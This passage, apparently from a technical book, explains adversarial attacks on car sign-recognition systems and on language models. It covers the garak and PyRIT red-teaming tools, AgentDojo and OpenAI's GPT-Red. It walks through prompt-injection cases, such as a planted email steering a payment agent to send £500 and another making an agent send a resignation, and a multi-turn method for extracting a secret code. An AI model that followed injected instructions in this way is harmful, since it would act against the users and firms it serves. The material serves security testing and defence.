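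A mask confines the alteration to chosen parts of the sign, such as two horizontal bars. The colour penalty steers the program away from colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The roughness term penalises the total difference between neighbouring pixels, because coarse, pixelated patches worked less well at a distance. Early patches also failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random in each round.

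Eykholt and colleagues put the stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it outdoors, starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 146 of 230 video frames, a model-level attack success rate of 63.5 per cent. They noted that a real vehicle would process the detector's output further before acting on it, and left the effect on a whole vehicle as an open question.

### Attacking a model that outsiders cannot inspect

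Carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition models, so a tester cannot compute gradients for them. A query-based attack such as HopSkipJump is hardly practical either, because every query would require a new print and another drive past the sign. That leaves a transfer attack, which works only if the car's model shares the surrogate model's weaknesses.

Patches are usually less effective against a model other than the one they were made for. Eykholt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on outdoor footage of stickers they had made to fool YOLO v2, and it missed the sign in only 47 of 249 frames (18.9 per cent).

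In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics company, made up for weak transfer by producing many signs and discarding most of them. They initially expected fewer than 5 per cent of their signs to work on a real car. Using classifiers they had trained themselves, they produced about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, displayed them on a television and photographed the screen from different angles and distances. They then ran the photographs through a different classifier and kept the roughly 100 signs that fooled it in more than 90 per cent of the views where it recognised the unaltered version.

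The team chose a final set from these by hand, printed it and drove a production car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. Around 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. These signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an unselected sign would work. The figure also depends on the team's scoring, which counted signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute as successes. Signs that the car ignored counted as failures, although a hiding attack aims to make the car ignore a sign.

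### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

Morgulis and colleagues had tested one car. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether published attacks worked on several cars, and chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were RP2, a 2019 attack called SIB, and FTE, which Jia and Lu designed for detectors that process live video (*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022).

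Nobody had released code for RP2, SIB or FTE, so the team rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time (63.5 in the original paper), SIB 84.5 (60.5) and FTE 98.7 (98.8). Weak copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results, though the rebuilt patches were not identical to the originals.

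The team prepared each of the three attacks on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. This produced 12 altered signs, and the team added two unaltered ones for comparison. The four cars, labelled C1 to C4, were recent models from leading brands. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper lists five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four the team tested. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. With three attacks and two surrogates, these five car-and-sign pairs give 30 combinations.

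The team ran the tests on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to keep conditions similar. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the range at which the car could detect an unaltered one. The car then drove past at 5 mph, the maximum allowed on the roof. They repeated every combination three times.

The car's own display determined whether an attack had succeeded. A hiding attack succeeded if the display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign. The three cars that recognise speed limits display a new one only when they are halfway past the sign. These are system-level successes, but they concern only what the car tells the driver, not how it moves. The display showed the unaltered signs in every run.

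| Attack | Transfer success rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 (Faster R-CNN surrogate, stop sign, C2) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 (YOLOv5 surrogate, stop sign, C2) |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Published transfer rates predicted these results poorly. FTE, which had the best published record, including a reported success against one unnamed production car, failed in every test. RP2 had the worst record but hid a stop sign from C2, although no patch hid the speed-limit sign from that car.

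The 51.6 and 6.67 per cent figures differ partly because they measure different things. RP2's 18.9 per cent is the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while 6.67 per cent is the share of combinations that kept the sign off a car's display. The second figure would probably be lower even if the patches worked equally well on the cars' models.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they added up the sales of all five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and used a single model to represent each brand.

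### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

While looking for the cause of the failures, the researchers discovered that some cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. C1 did not store the sign, but C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as though it were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, whereas these three cars kept it until they had passed the location, however long that took.

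With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed every time the car has a chance to detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments, each independent of the others, and the patch works 90 per cent of the time at each. It hides the sign for the whole approach with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35,

or 35 per cent. A false-sign attack needs only one success. Even a poor patch that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment will put a false sign on the display with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

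Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics that use measurements from ordinary detectors. They divide the approach into n distance bands and measure the attack's success rate per frame in each: f₁ to fₙ for hiding, g₁ to gₙ for a false sign. If d is the distance at which detection begins, v the car's speed and t the time the car needs to store a sign, each band contains k = d/(nvt) moments. The estimated system-level success rates are

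hiding: f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

false sign: 1 − (1 − g₁)ᵏ × (1 − g₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − gₙ)ᵏ.

The researchers printed stop signs with the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table compares the usual per-frame average with their system-level estimate, first for the detector each attack was designed on and then for six others.

| Attack | Original detector, per frame | Original detector, system-level estimate | Six other detectors, per frame | Six other detectors, system-level estimate |
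|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hid the sign from its original detector in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Averaging the rates across distances obscures this low result, whereas multiplying them gives a figure that depends mostly on it. The correction has the opposite effect for false signs. The estimate for SIB's false-sign version is 87.6 per cent on the original detector and 64.2 per cent on the six others.

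The estimates are rough because nobody outside the companies knows t, and the experiments showed only that one second is enough. For RP2 on its original detector at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 per cent if t is one second and about 2 per cent if t is half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

The formula also treats the moments as independent, which they probably aren't. Two frames a moment apart show nearly the same sign in nearly the same light, so a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next. Multiplying the rates would then make hiding the sign look harder than it is. The roof tests produced either three successes out of three or none, which fits with the moments of an approach tending to succeed or fail together.

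Memory does not explain the pattern across the cars either. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it stored no signs, and C2, which did store them, was the only car on which any attack succeeded. The scoring rule may explain part of this. If a brief appearance of the stop sign on C1's display counted as a failed attack, a patch had to work throughout the approach on C1 too. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they could not determine why C2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable.

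The low test speed is the main limit on applying the result to roads. A car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but just over two at 30 mph. If the car has one chance per second to detect the sign, and the patch defeats each attempt 90 per cent of the time, the sign stays hidden in about 25 per cent of slow approaches and 81 per cent of fast ones. On this reasoning, the roof tests made hiding attacks unusually difficult, and the same patches might do better in traffic. Motion blur could make the patches less effective, but the study did not measure it.

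Three runs per sign is also a small sample, even when all three agree. The team explains that testing one car took over two hours because somebody had to change the signs by hand and drive back to the start each time. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

### False signs on two production cars

If the reasoning about memory is right, false signs should work much better on real cars than hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two commercial systems in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study.

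DiffSign changes a picture through a text-to-image model instead of pixel by pixel. Two other models provide feedback. A surrogate detector, YOLOv5, measures how strongly the picture registers as the chosen sign, and the other measures how well it matches a description such as a ghost or a panda. The aim is a poster that looks like graffiti or an advertisement to people. In a survey of 121 participants, 21 per cent took the altered pictures for a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. The disguise was far from perfect, as only 41 per cent thought the altered pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

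The researchers placed the posters in front of the cars or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. Someone in the back seat watched the display. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site to clear its memory and keep one success from carrying over into the next run. In 97 per cent of runs the display showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning.

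This strongly supports the prediction, but the comparison is not clean, because DiffSign is a newer attack than the three that failed on the roof and the signs were different. The tests also covered only two cars on a sunny afternoon. In separate filming with an ordinary camera and detector, the success rate per frame for a false stop sign fell from 85.4 per cent in sunshine to 47.8 per cent at night.

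A false sign on the display does not necessarily change how a car drives. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with older attacks, including SIB's false stop sign. DiffSign made the simulated car stop in all ten trials, and SIB in none. The detector recognised SIB's poster only at close range, too late to influence the car's decision. One detection may be enough for a display that stores signs, but to make the car brake, an attacker needs early and sustained detection.

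*Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a similar gap. In its attack, pedestrians in printed T-shirts stand together to make a detector report a stop sign. In several tests the detector often made this mistake, but the vehicle did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future research.

### Transferable and motion-aware patches

Two attacks from 2026 address weaknesses that the roof tests exposed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tackles poor transfer between detectors. Its method, AdvAD, optimises one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and the patch is meant to exploit weaknesses common to both. During training, AdvAD adjusts the weight of each detector and blanks out random parts of the patch so that the effect does not depend on one small area.

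They measure the damage by mean average precision, a score for detectors on which 100 is perfect. Their main comparison uses three detectors, but two were used to train the patch, so only the third, SSD, tests transfer to an unfamiliar model. On a standard set of photographs, SSD scored 52.1 with plain white patches on the objects, 37.5 with the strongest rival attack and 32.1 with AdvAD. Adding SSD to the training lowered its score only to 30.7, which suggests the patch transfers well to this detector. SSD scored 32.2 without the adjustable weights, so they contributed almost nothing.

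Zhu and colleagues also placed patches on simulated trucks and photographed printed patches outdoors and indoors. They show examples of missed objects but give no success rate for the printed patches, and they did not test a commercial vehicle.

*MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a clothing pattern that targets a person detector, and addresses the brief moments in which the detector recovers. The team rebuilt real driving scenes in three dimensions from camera and laser data, and added animated pedestrians who walk, run and pass behind objects. This extends expectation over transformation from separate views to whole sequences.

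A new term in the loss compares neighbouring frames. If D is the detector's confidence that it has found the person, the term is

the average, over each pair of neighbouring frames, of (higher D − lower D).

The program treats the lower value as fixed, so it can reduce the term only by improving the patch in the frame where the patch works less well. Without this term, the attack success rate across the test frames fell from 85.0 to 74.5 per cent on YOLOv5, the detector used to train the patch. Removing the pedestrians' movement lowered it further, to 59.8 per cent.

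The team tried the YOLOv5 patch on 15 other models. It beat the older attacks on all of them, but its success rate ranged from 82.5 per cent on SSD to 19.1 per cent on VisionReasoner-7B, a vision-language model. Cars that use a very different model from the surrogate may therefore still be hard to attack.

The physical test again involved no commercial vehicle. It used a camera and YOLOv5, so it was white-box. The detector found a walking person wearing the patch in 7.5 per cent of daytime frames and 25.4 per cent of night-time frames. At 20 frames a second, a common rate for car cameras, the daytime figure equals an average of three detections every two seconds. The test did not examine how a real car's software combines frames, so it does not show whether that rate would be enough for the car to register the person.

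Older attacks can still fool current classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stuck two RP2 bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four current types of classifier identified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after a new kind of training. However, the researchers took the farthest photograph from 4.6 metres, and a car would normally detect the sign long before it came that close.

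## garak and PyRIT automate attacks on language models

An attacker can reach a chatbot just by typing, without a printer or camera. But text can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so the attacker has to replace whole words or characters and search through the combinations.

The free program TextAttack (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) automated this search for text classifiers. It builds each attack from four parts. A goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has worked. Constraints rule out changes that would break the grammar or alter the meaning. A transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and a search method selects which of them to try.

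TextFooler, one of the program's 16 ready-made attacks, can target a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The attack ranks the words in a review by how much each one affects the model's score, then tries replacements, starting with the most important word. It discards any replacement that is a different part of speech or that makes the sentence too different from the original, according to an automatic measure of similarity. In the paper's example, a classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99 per cent confidence. After TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labelled the phrase as negative with 100 per cent confidence.

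Morris and colleagues also attacked a small classifier that labelled 77.3 per cent of its test sentences correctly. Under TextFooler its accuracy fell to 2.2 per cent. Training the classifier on TextFooler's output raised its accuracy under attack to 29.6 per cent but lowered its accuracy on unaltered sentences to 61.9 per cent.

A goal function for a classifier only has to compare two labels. TextAttack can also attack translation models, with goals such as changing every word of the output, which a program can check just as easily. Such comparisons can't be used to tell whether a chatbot has given advice it should have withheld, because the advice can be worded in countless ways. The constraints that keep an altered review close to the original also serve no purpose when somebody is trying to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret, because there is no original text to preserve.

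### garak as a scanner

garak, which NVIDIA maintains, is the nearest equivalent of a vulnerability scanner for language models. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, with prompts in place of packets.

A connector, which garak calls a generator, links the program to the system under test. It can be any code that takes text and returns text, so a tester can scan either a bare model or a finished product with its filters in place. This choice determines whether a successful attack counts as model-level or system-level.

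Each probe sends prompts that test for one kind of weakness, such as prompt injection or the leaking of training data, and may send thousands in a run. Optional "buffs" change the prompts before they reach the model, for instance by paraphrasing, translating or encoding them. Detectors then check the replies. The simplest search for telltale words, while others are small classifiers trained to recognize, for example, abusive language.

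Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. garak checks each recommended name against the public registry, so the test does not depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. Most failures cannot be checked this way. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword detector can find only the known problem it was written for, and they call automatic detection in general a severely challenging open problem.

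At the end of a run, garak writes a full log, a separate "hit log" of the prompts that worked and a summary page. Users can also upload their findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit catalogue that partly provides the list of known flaws AI testers lack.

The program has grown considerably since the paper. Version 0.18.0, current in December 2026, has more than 190 probes, including some for images, audio and agents, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. By default it sends each prompt only five times, so a prompt that works one time in ten has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of failing on every attempt.

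NVIDIA also gives an example in which the newer of two models did worse. garak hid instructions in various text encodings and sent them to an early GPT-3 variant and to ChatGPT. Only two of the encodings worked against the GPT-3 variant, but ChatGPT was much more susceptible, probably because a model can't follow an encoded instruction unless it can decode it.

Most of the original probes sent a fixed list of prompts. In one exception, Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, on conversations in which people had provoked abusive replies. The trained model then conversed with seven target models, and a classifier counted their abusive replies. The rate ranged from 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. These figures are rough because the paper gives the sample as ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in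 another. An eighth test failed because Cohere, the model's provider, blocked the attacker's messages as too abusive.

### PyRIT as a kit for campaigns

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in 2024 after finding that Counterfit did not suit generative AI. garak comes with ready-to-run tests, whereas PyRIT began as a set of components that red teams could use to script their own campaigns.

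PyRIT is built from parts that Microsoft compares to Lego bricks. A dataset holds the goals and opening prompts. A converter changes a prompt, such as by translating it, turning it into a Word document or writing it across a picture, and testers can chain converters. A target receives the resulting prompt. Scorers grade the reply, and a database called the memory stores every message and score. An attack, called an orchestrator in earlier versions, runs the whole sequence.

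| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system under test | generator | target |
| Supply the prompts | probe | dataset and attack |
| Change a prompt before sending it | buff | converter |
| Decide whether the reply is a failure | detector | scorer |
| Keep the record | report and hit log | memory |

A PyRIT target can be something other than a language model, such as a storage folder. To test an indirect prompt injection, a tester can make the folder the first target, and PyRIT saves a document containing the planted instruction there. The second target is the assistant that later reads the folder.

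Microsoft's red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot assistants and of the Phi-3 language models before their release. The attacks range from passing a prompt through a converter to using half a dozen generative models to write an attack and refine it over many turns. Microsoft credits PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

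The two programs have since become more alike. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1, also current in December 2026, lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the original programming kit. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* guide includes a family of tests named after garak, and garak now has probes that adapt to the target's replies. Both projects are much better maintained than Counterfit or Arsenal, but frequent releases can create extra work for users. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes that version 1.0.0, released in July 2026, renamed core concepts and changed the memory format, so teams must convert older scripts and stored results before reusing them.

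Microsoft also offers PyRIT as a managed service, which runs PyRIT's attacks against a customer's model or application and reports an attack success rate. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a preview of the service in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications.

### One dummy secret, two kinds of test

Suppose the haulage company from the earlier examples adds a support chatbot to its website. The bot's hidden instructions contain a staff discount code that it must never reveal. For the test, the company replaces the real code with a dummy code that appears nowhere else and gives no discount.

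The tester first runs a scanner such as garak. They connect it to the address customers use, so the test includes the company's filters. They select probes that try to extract hidden instructions and add a detector that searches each reply for the dummy code. The scanner sends each of 40 prompts five times and collects 200 replies.

Three of the 200 replies contain the code, so the scanner marks the row as a failure, with an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent. In the hit log, the tester sees that all three came from the same prompt, which worked three times out of five. An attacker who found that prompt could use it to get the code, even though the other 39 prompts failed.

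The dummy code is a good way to tell whether an attack succeeded because, like Metasploit's "vulnerable" result, it requires the tester to retrieve something that only a successful attack could produce. Checking for the code can still miss a leak, for example if the bot writes it backwards or with spaces between the letters.

A scanner that works through a fixed list also never follows up a promising reply. For that, the tester turns to a multi-turn attack in PyRIT, which usually involves three models: an attacker that writes the messages, the target (here, the support bot) and a judge model that grades the replies. The run goes roughly like this:

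1. The tester gives the attacker its objective, which is to make the bot reveal the code, and sets a limit of ten turns.
2. The attacker writes a first message. It might ask an innocent question about current discounts.
3. The bot replies that it can't share staff codes, and thereby confirms that they exist.
4. The judge compares the reply with the objective and returns "false", usually with a reason.
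5. The attacker receives the reply and the judge's verdict, and uses both to write the next message.
6. The run ends when the judge returns "true" or the attacker reaches the tenth turn.

Several published attacks follow this pattern with different strategies. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Tree of Attacks develops several lines of conversation at once and drops the weak ones. In all of them, the judge provides both the feedback that guides the search and the final result.

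That dual role makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If the bot invents a code on the fourth turn, as language models sometimes do, and the judge accepts it as the secret, the attack ends immediately, because a "true" score stops a multi-turn attack (Microsoft, 2026). The false alarm records a success that never happened and stops an attack that might have found the real code on the sixth turn. In this test, the tester can prevent the problem by searching for the dummy code first and using the judge only for disguised leaks. Most objectives, such as getting a bot to write something hateful, don't allow such a check.

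### How often the judge is wrong

Microsoft tests PyRIT's judges on replies that people have already labelled. For yes-or-no judges, it measures accuracy, precision and recall, according to the company's *Scorer Evaluations*. Precision is the share of replies the judge marked as successes that people also labelled as successes, and recall is the share of replies people labelled as successes that the judge also marked. Judges usually grade harm on a five-point scale. People often differ about degrees of harm, so Microsoft also calculates how much the human raters agree with one another.

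Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* page, written for a development build of version 0.14, lists one judge's performance figures beside the results of a sample run. The judge had 89.4 per cent accuracy, 87.8 per cent precision and 90.6 per cent recall. These figures are consistent with a set of about 400 labelled replies, of which slightly under half were real successes. They imply that the judge wrongly reported about 12 per cent of failed attacks as successes.

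That matters little if most attacks succeed, but it matters a great deal if few do. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, really work. A judge with these error rates would produce the following result:

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack really worked | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attack really failed | 115 | 865 | 980 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

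The reported attack success rate is 13.3 per cent, more than six times the true rate of 2 per cent, and 115 of the 133 reported successes are false. If the developers improve the model and halve the true rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate falls only to 12.5 per cent, a change that could easily be mistaken for random variation.

If p is the true rate, r the reported rate, R the judge's recall and F its false positive rate, then

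r = R × p + F × (1 − p), and so p = (r − F) / (R − F).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It requires reliable values for R and F. When p is low, a small error in F can cause an error in the estimate that is larger than p itself.

In Microsoft's sample run, PyRIT first sent 21 harmful requests to a GPT-4o model without any attack technique, as a baseline, and the judge reported three successes, or 14 per cent. A judge with a false positive rate of 12 per cent would be expected to report two or three successes even if the model had refused all 21 requests. The real false positive rate may have been lower, because a plain refusal is easy to recognise and the labelled set probably contained harder cases. Readers cannot tell from the reported 14 per cent alone how many of the three successes were false positives.

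The result is weaker still because the same GPT-4o model was both target and judge, so the judge may have missed the kinds of mistakes the target makes. The judge also checked only whether the target had refused and counted any other reply as a successful attack, so a support bot that changed the subject would have failed the test without revealing anything.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. In an adaptive scenario, PyRIT makes up to three attempts at each objective by default and stops at the first success. It usually picks the technique with the best record so far, but one time in five it picks at random. If the judge's errors are independent, an objective on which all three attempts would fail has a 31 per cent chance of being counted as a success. Because the record consists of the judge's verdicts, PyRIT may also come to favour the technique whose failures the judge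 most often mistakes for successes.

The rate also depends on what the program counts. In a second sample run, with seven objectives, Microsoft reports an overall success rate of 46 per cent. That figure covers 28 results: seven baseline requests, 14 adaptive attempts and a summary for each objective, so it counts every adaptive success twice. The adaptive attacks succeeded in 6 of 14 attempts (43 per cent) and on 6 of 7 objectives (86 per cent), against 1 of 7 for the baseline.

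### The case for automation and its limits

The strongest reason to automate is scale. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* argues that there are too many possible attacks for people to cover by hand, and that repeated tests let a team estimate how likely a failure is. A person typing into a chatbot for an afternoon cannot collect 200 replies to the same set of prompts, and would struggle to repeat the test exactly after the chatbot's next update.

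Automation also lets people who have never attacked a model take part in red-teaming. Aracan (2026) wrote *Red team your AI model with garak* for developers who have just released an internal chatbot and don't know what "jailbreak" means when the security team asks about it.

One criticism of these tools is that they test what is easy to prompt and score. A scanner can send thousands of requests for abusive language because each takes one message and a classifier can grade the reply. Testing whether a support bot gradually misleads a confused customer about a refund is much harder to automate. A team that relies on these tools may therefore get a long report on the failures that are easiest to count. Fixed prompts also become less useful over time because developers train new models on the published ones. Derczynski and colleagues expect scores on such prompt sets to keep rising while the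 sets become less representative of real attacks.

Both tools are also limited in what they can test beyond the conversation. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues placed insufficient access controls and the running of malicious code outside garak's scope, and recommended using it with other security tools. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, evaluated PyRIT for AI agents in 2026 and found that it does not natively model an agent's state. A judge that reads only the final message may miss a harmful action the agent took earlier. This matters more as language models gain access to email and payment systems.

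The toolmakers mostly agree with the criticism and say they never meant the tools to work alone. Derczynski and colleagues write that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because every user configures the program differently and the same output can be harmful in one product and harmless in another. They want garak to help people explore a model and write a policy for it, and they argue that without a policy there is no failure to detect. Microsoft's red team also says people remain essential, and PyRIT's makers explain in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* that a person can edit the attacker's next message or decide the final score.

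This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but a weaker one of how they present results. garak prints a failure rate and the word "FAIL", and Microsoft's managed service reports an attack success rate. Busy users will compare these numbers whatever the documentation advises. Rubinlake sensibly recommends running PyRIT every night or before a release, having a security engineer review what it finds, and not letting its scores block a release automatically.

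Another complaint is that the tools still require too much expertise. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* points out that an operator has to configure garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo by hand, and proposes Dreadnode's agent as the remedy. An agent would save time, but it would not make the judge more accurate. A stronger attacker, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, would not either, and it might just get better at producing replies that the judge wrongly accepts.

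### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Promptfoo takes a third approach, in which developers describe their tests in a configuration file and run them whenever they change an application. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, once the deal closed. The companies did not disclose the price, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives a reported valuation of $86 million in July 2025.

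Promptfoo's founders said that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep it open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI also says in its announcement that work on the open-source project will continue.

The deal gives a company ownership of a popular tool that tests its models. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly sell AI products and control the tools that many customers use to check them. None of this shows that any of the three has weakened a test. Neglect is the more likely danger, because the owner decides which attacks its staff add, which rival models they keep supporting and which judge the program uses by default.

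Open code gives users some protection, since anyone can read the tests, and PyRIT's developers have already copied techniques from garak. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* reports that NVIDIA has committed to keeping garak under its current open licence. But someone still has to pay to maintain a copied tool. A company choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's would benefit from repeating the important tests with a program that neither developer owns.

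## OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps. An attack that would make a chatbot write something it shouldn't can make an agent send money or delete files. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent, because an indirect prompt injection can place instructions in a web page, email, file or tool result that the agent reads while working for someone else.

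Suppose the haulage company's accounts clerk has an agent that reads the company's email and pays its bills. The clerk asks it to pay a garage for a repair. An outsider has emailed the company an instruction to transfer £500 to a different account. The agent has to search the inbox for the garage's bill, so it reads the outsider's email too. The clerk's request and the outsider's instruction both reach the model as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the one it should follow.

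It is easier to tell whether an attack has worked on an agent than on a chatbot. A judge model can be wrong about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, but someone testing a payment agent can check whether £500 has left the account.

### Two tasks and two checks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test built on this principle. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email and a calendar, all filled with dummy data. Within each setting, it pairs every user task, such as paying a bill, with every injection task, which is something the attacker wants, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases in all, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts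 the current number at over 900.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated setting. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a judge model because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. For the clerk's agent, the two checks allow four outcomes:

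| | £500 sent to the outsider | £500 not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Garage paid | The attack works and the clerk may notice nothing | The agent resists the attack and does its job |
| Garage not paid | The attack replaces the clerk's task | The attack fails, but so does the agent |

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met. It also reports how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack. An agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would get a perfect score if it were judged on attack success rate alone.

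He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *PIPETTE* using PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious tool results. In 420 AgentDojo cases, they attacked an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with injections that imitate conversation formatting. The filter cut the attack success rate from 46.2 to 0.2 per cent, but it also cut the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task from 31.9 to 16.2 per cent.

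Testers still have to decide which outcomes count as a successful attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on AgentDojo in which people's attacks counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The automated attacks in the same study only had to meet the attacker's goal. The stricter rule suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but the difference makes the two success rates hard to compare.

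### From the Atlas attacker to GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained attackers by reinforcement learning instead of relying on a fixed list of injections or a general-purpose model told to act as an attacker. In this training, a model tries many attacks and a program adjusts it to make the successful kinds more likely. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the idea to indirect injections. Earlier automated methods had worked poorly on these because attackers' goals vary too much for a single grader. OpenAI acknowledged that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work.

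OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a later attacker that targeted the agent in Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI has since shut down, according to VKTR. The attacker tested a draft injection in a simulator, which ran the agent against the draft and returned a record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again, several times if necessary. Seeing that reasoning gave it an advantage over real attackers, who would not have access to it.

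In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but warned that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

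OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, introduced the company's strongest attacker up to that point. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a usable product. Each training scenario has its own threat model and definition of success. For example, GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. The Hacker News (2026) lists sample attacks such as giving fraudulent payment instructions, uploading a file of passwords and disabling two-factor authentication.

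The training method is self-play, in which GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task. OpenAI describes these rewards only in words, but He and colleagues give a common version as a formula. Let A be 1 if the agent meets the attacker's goal and 0 if not, and let U be 1 if it completes the user's task and 0 if not. Then

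attacker's reward = A

defender's reward = U × (1 − A).

The clerk's agent would earn a reward only in the top right cell of the table. It earns nothing for refusing to work, which is the main difference from training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

Two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, show how such rewards can change a model. The attacker writes a group of injections for one scenario, and the program calculates for each injection

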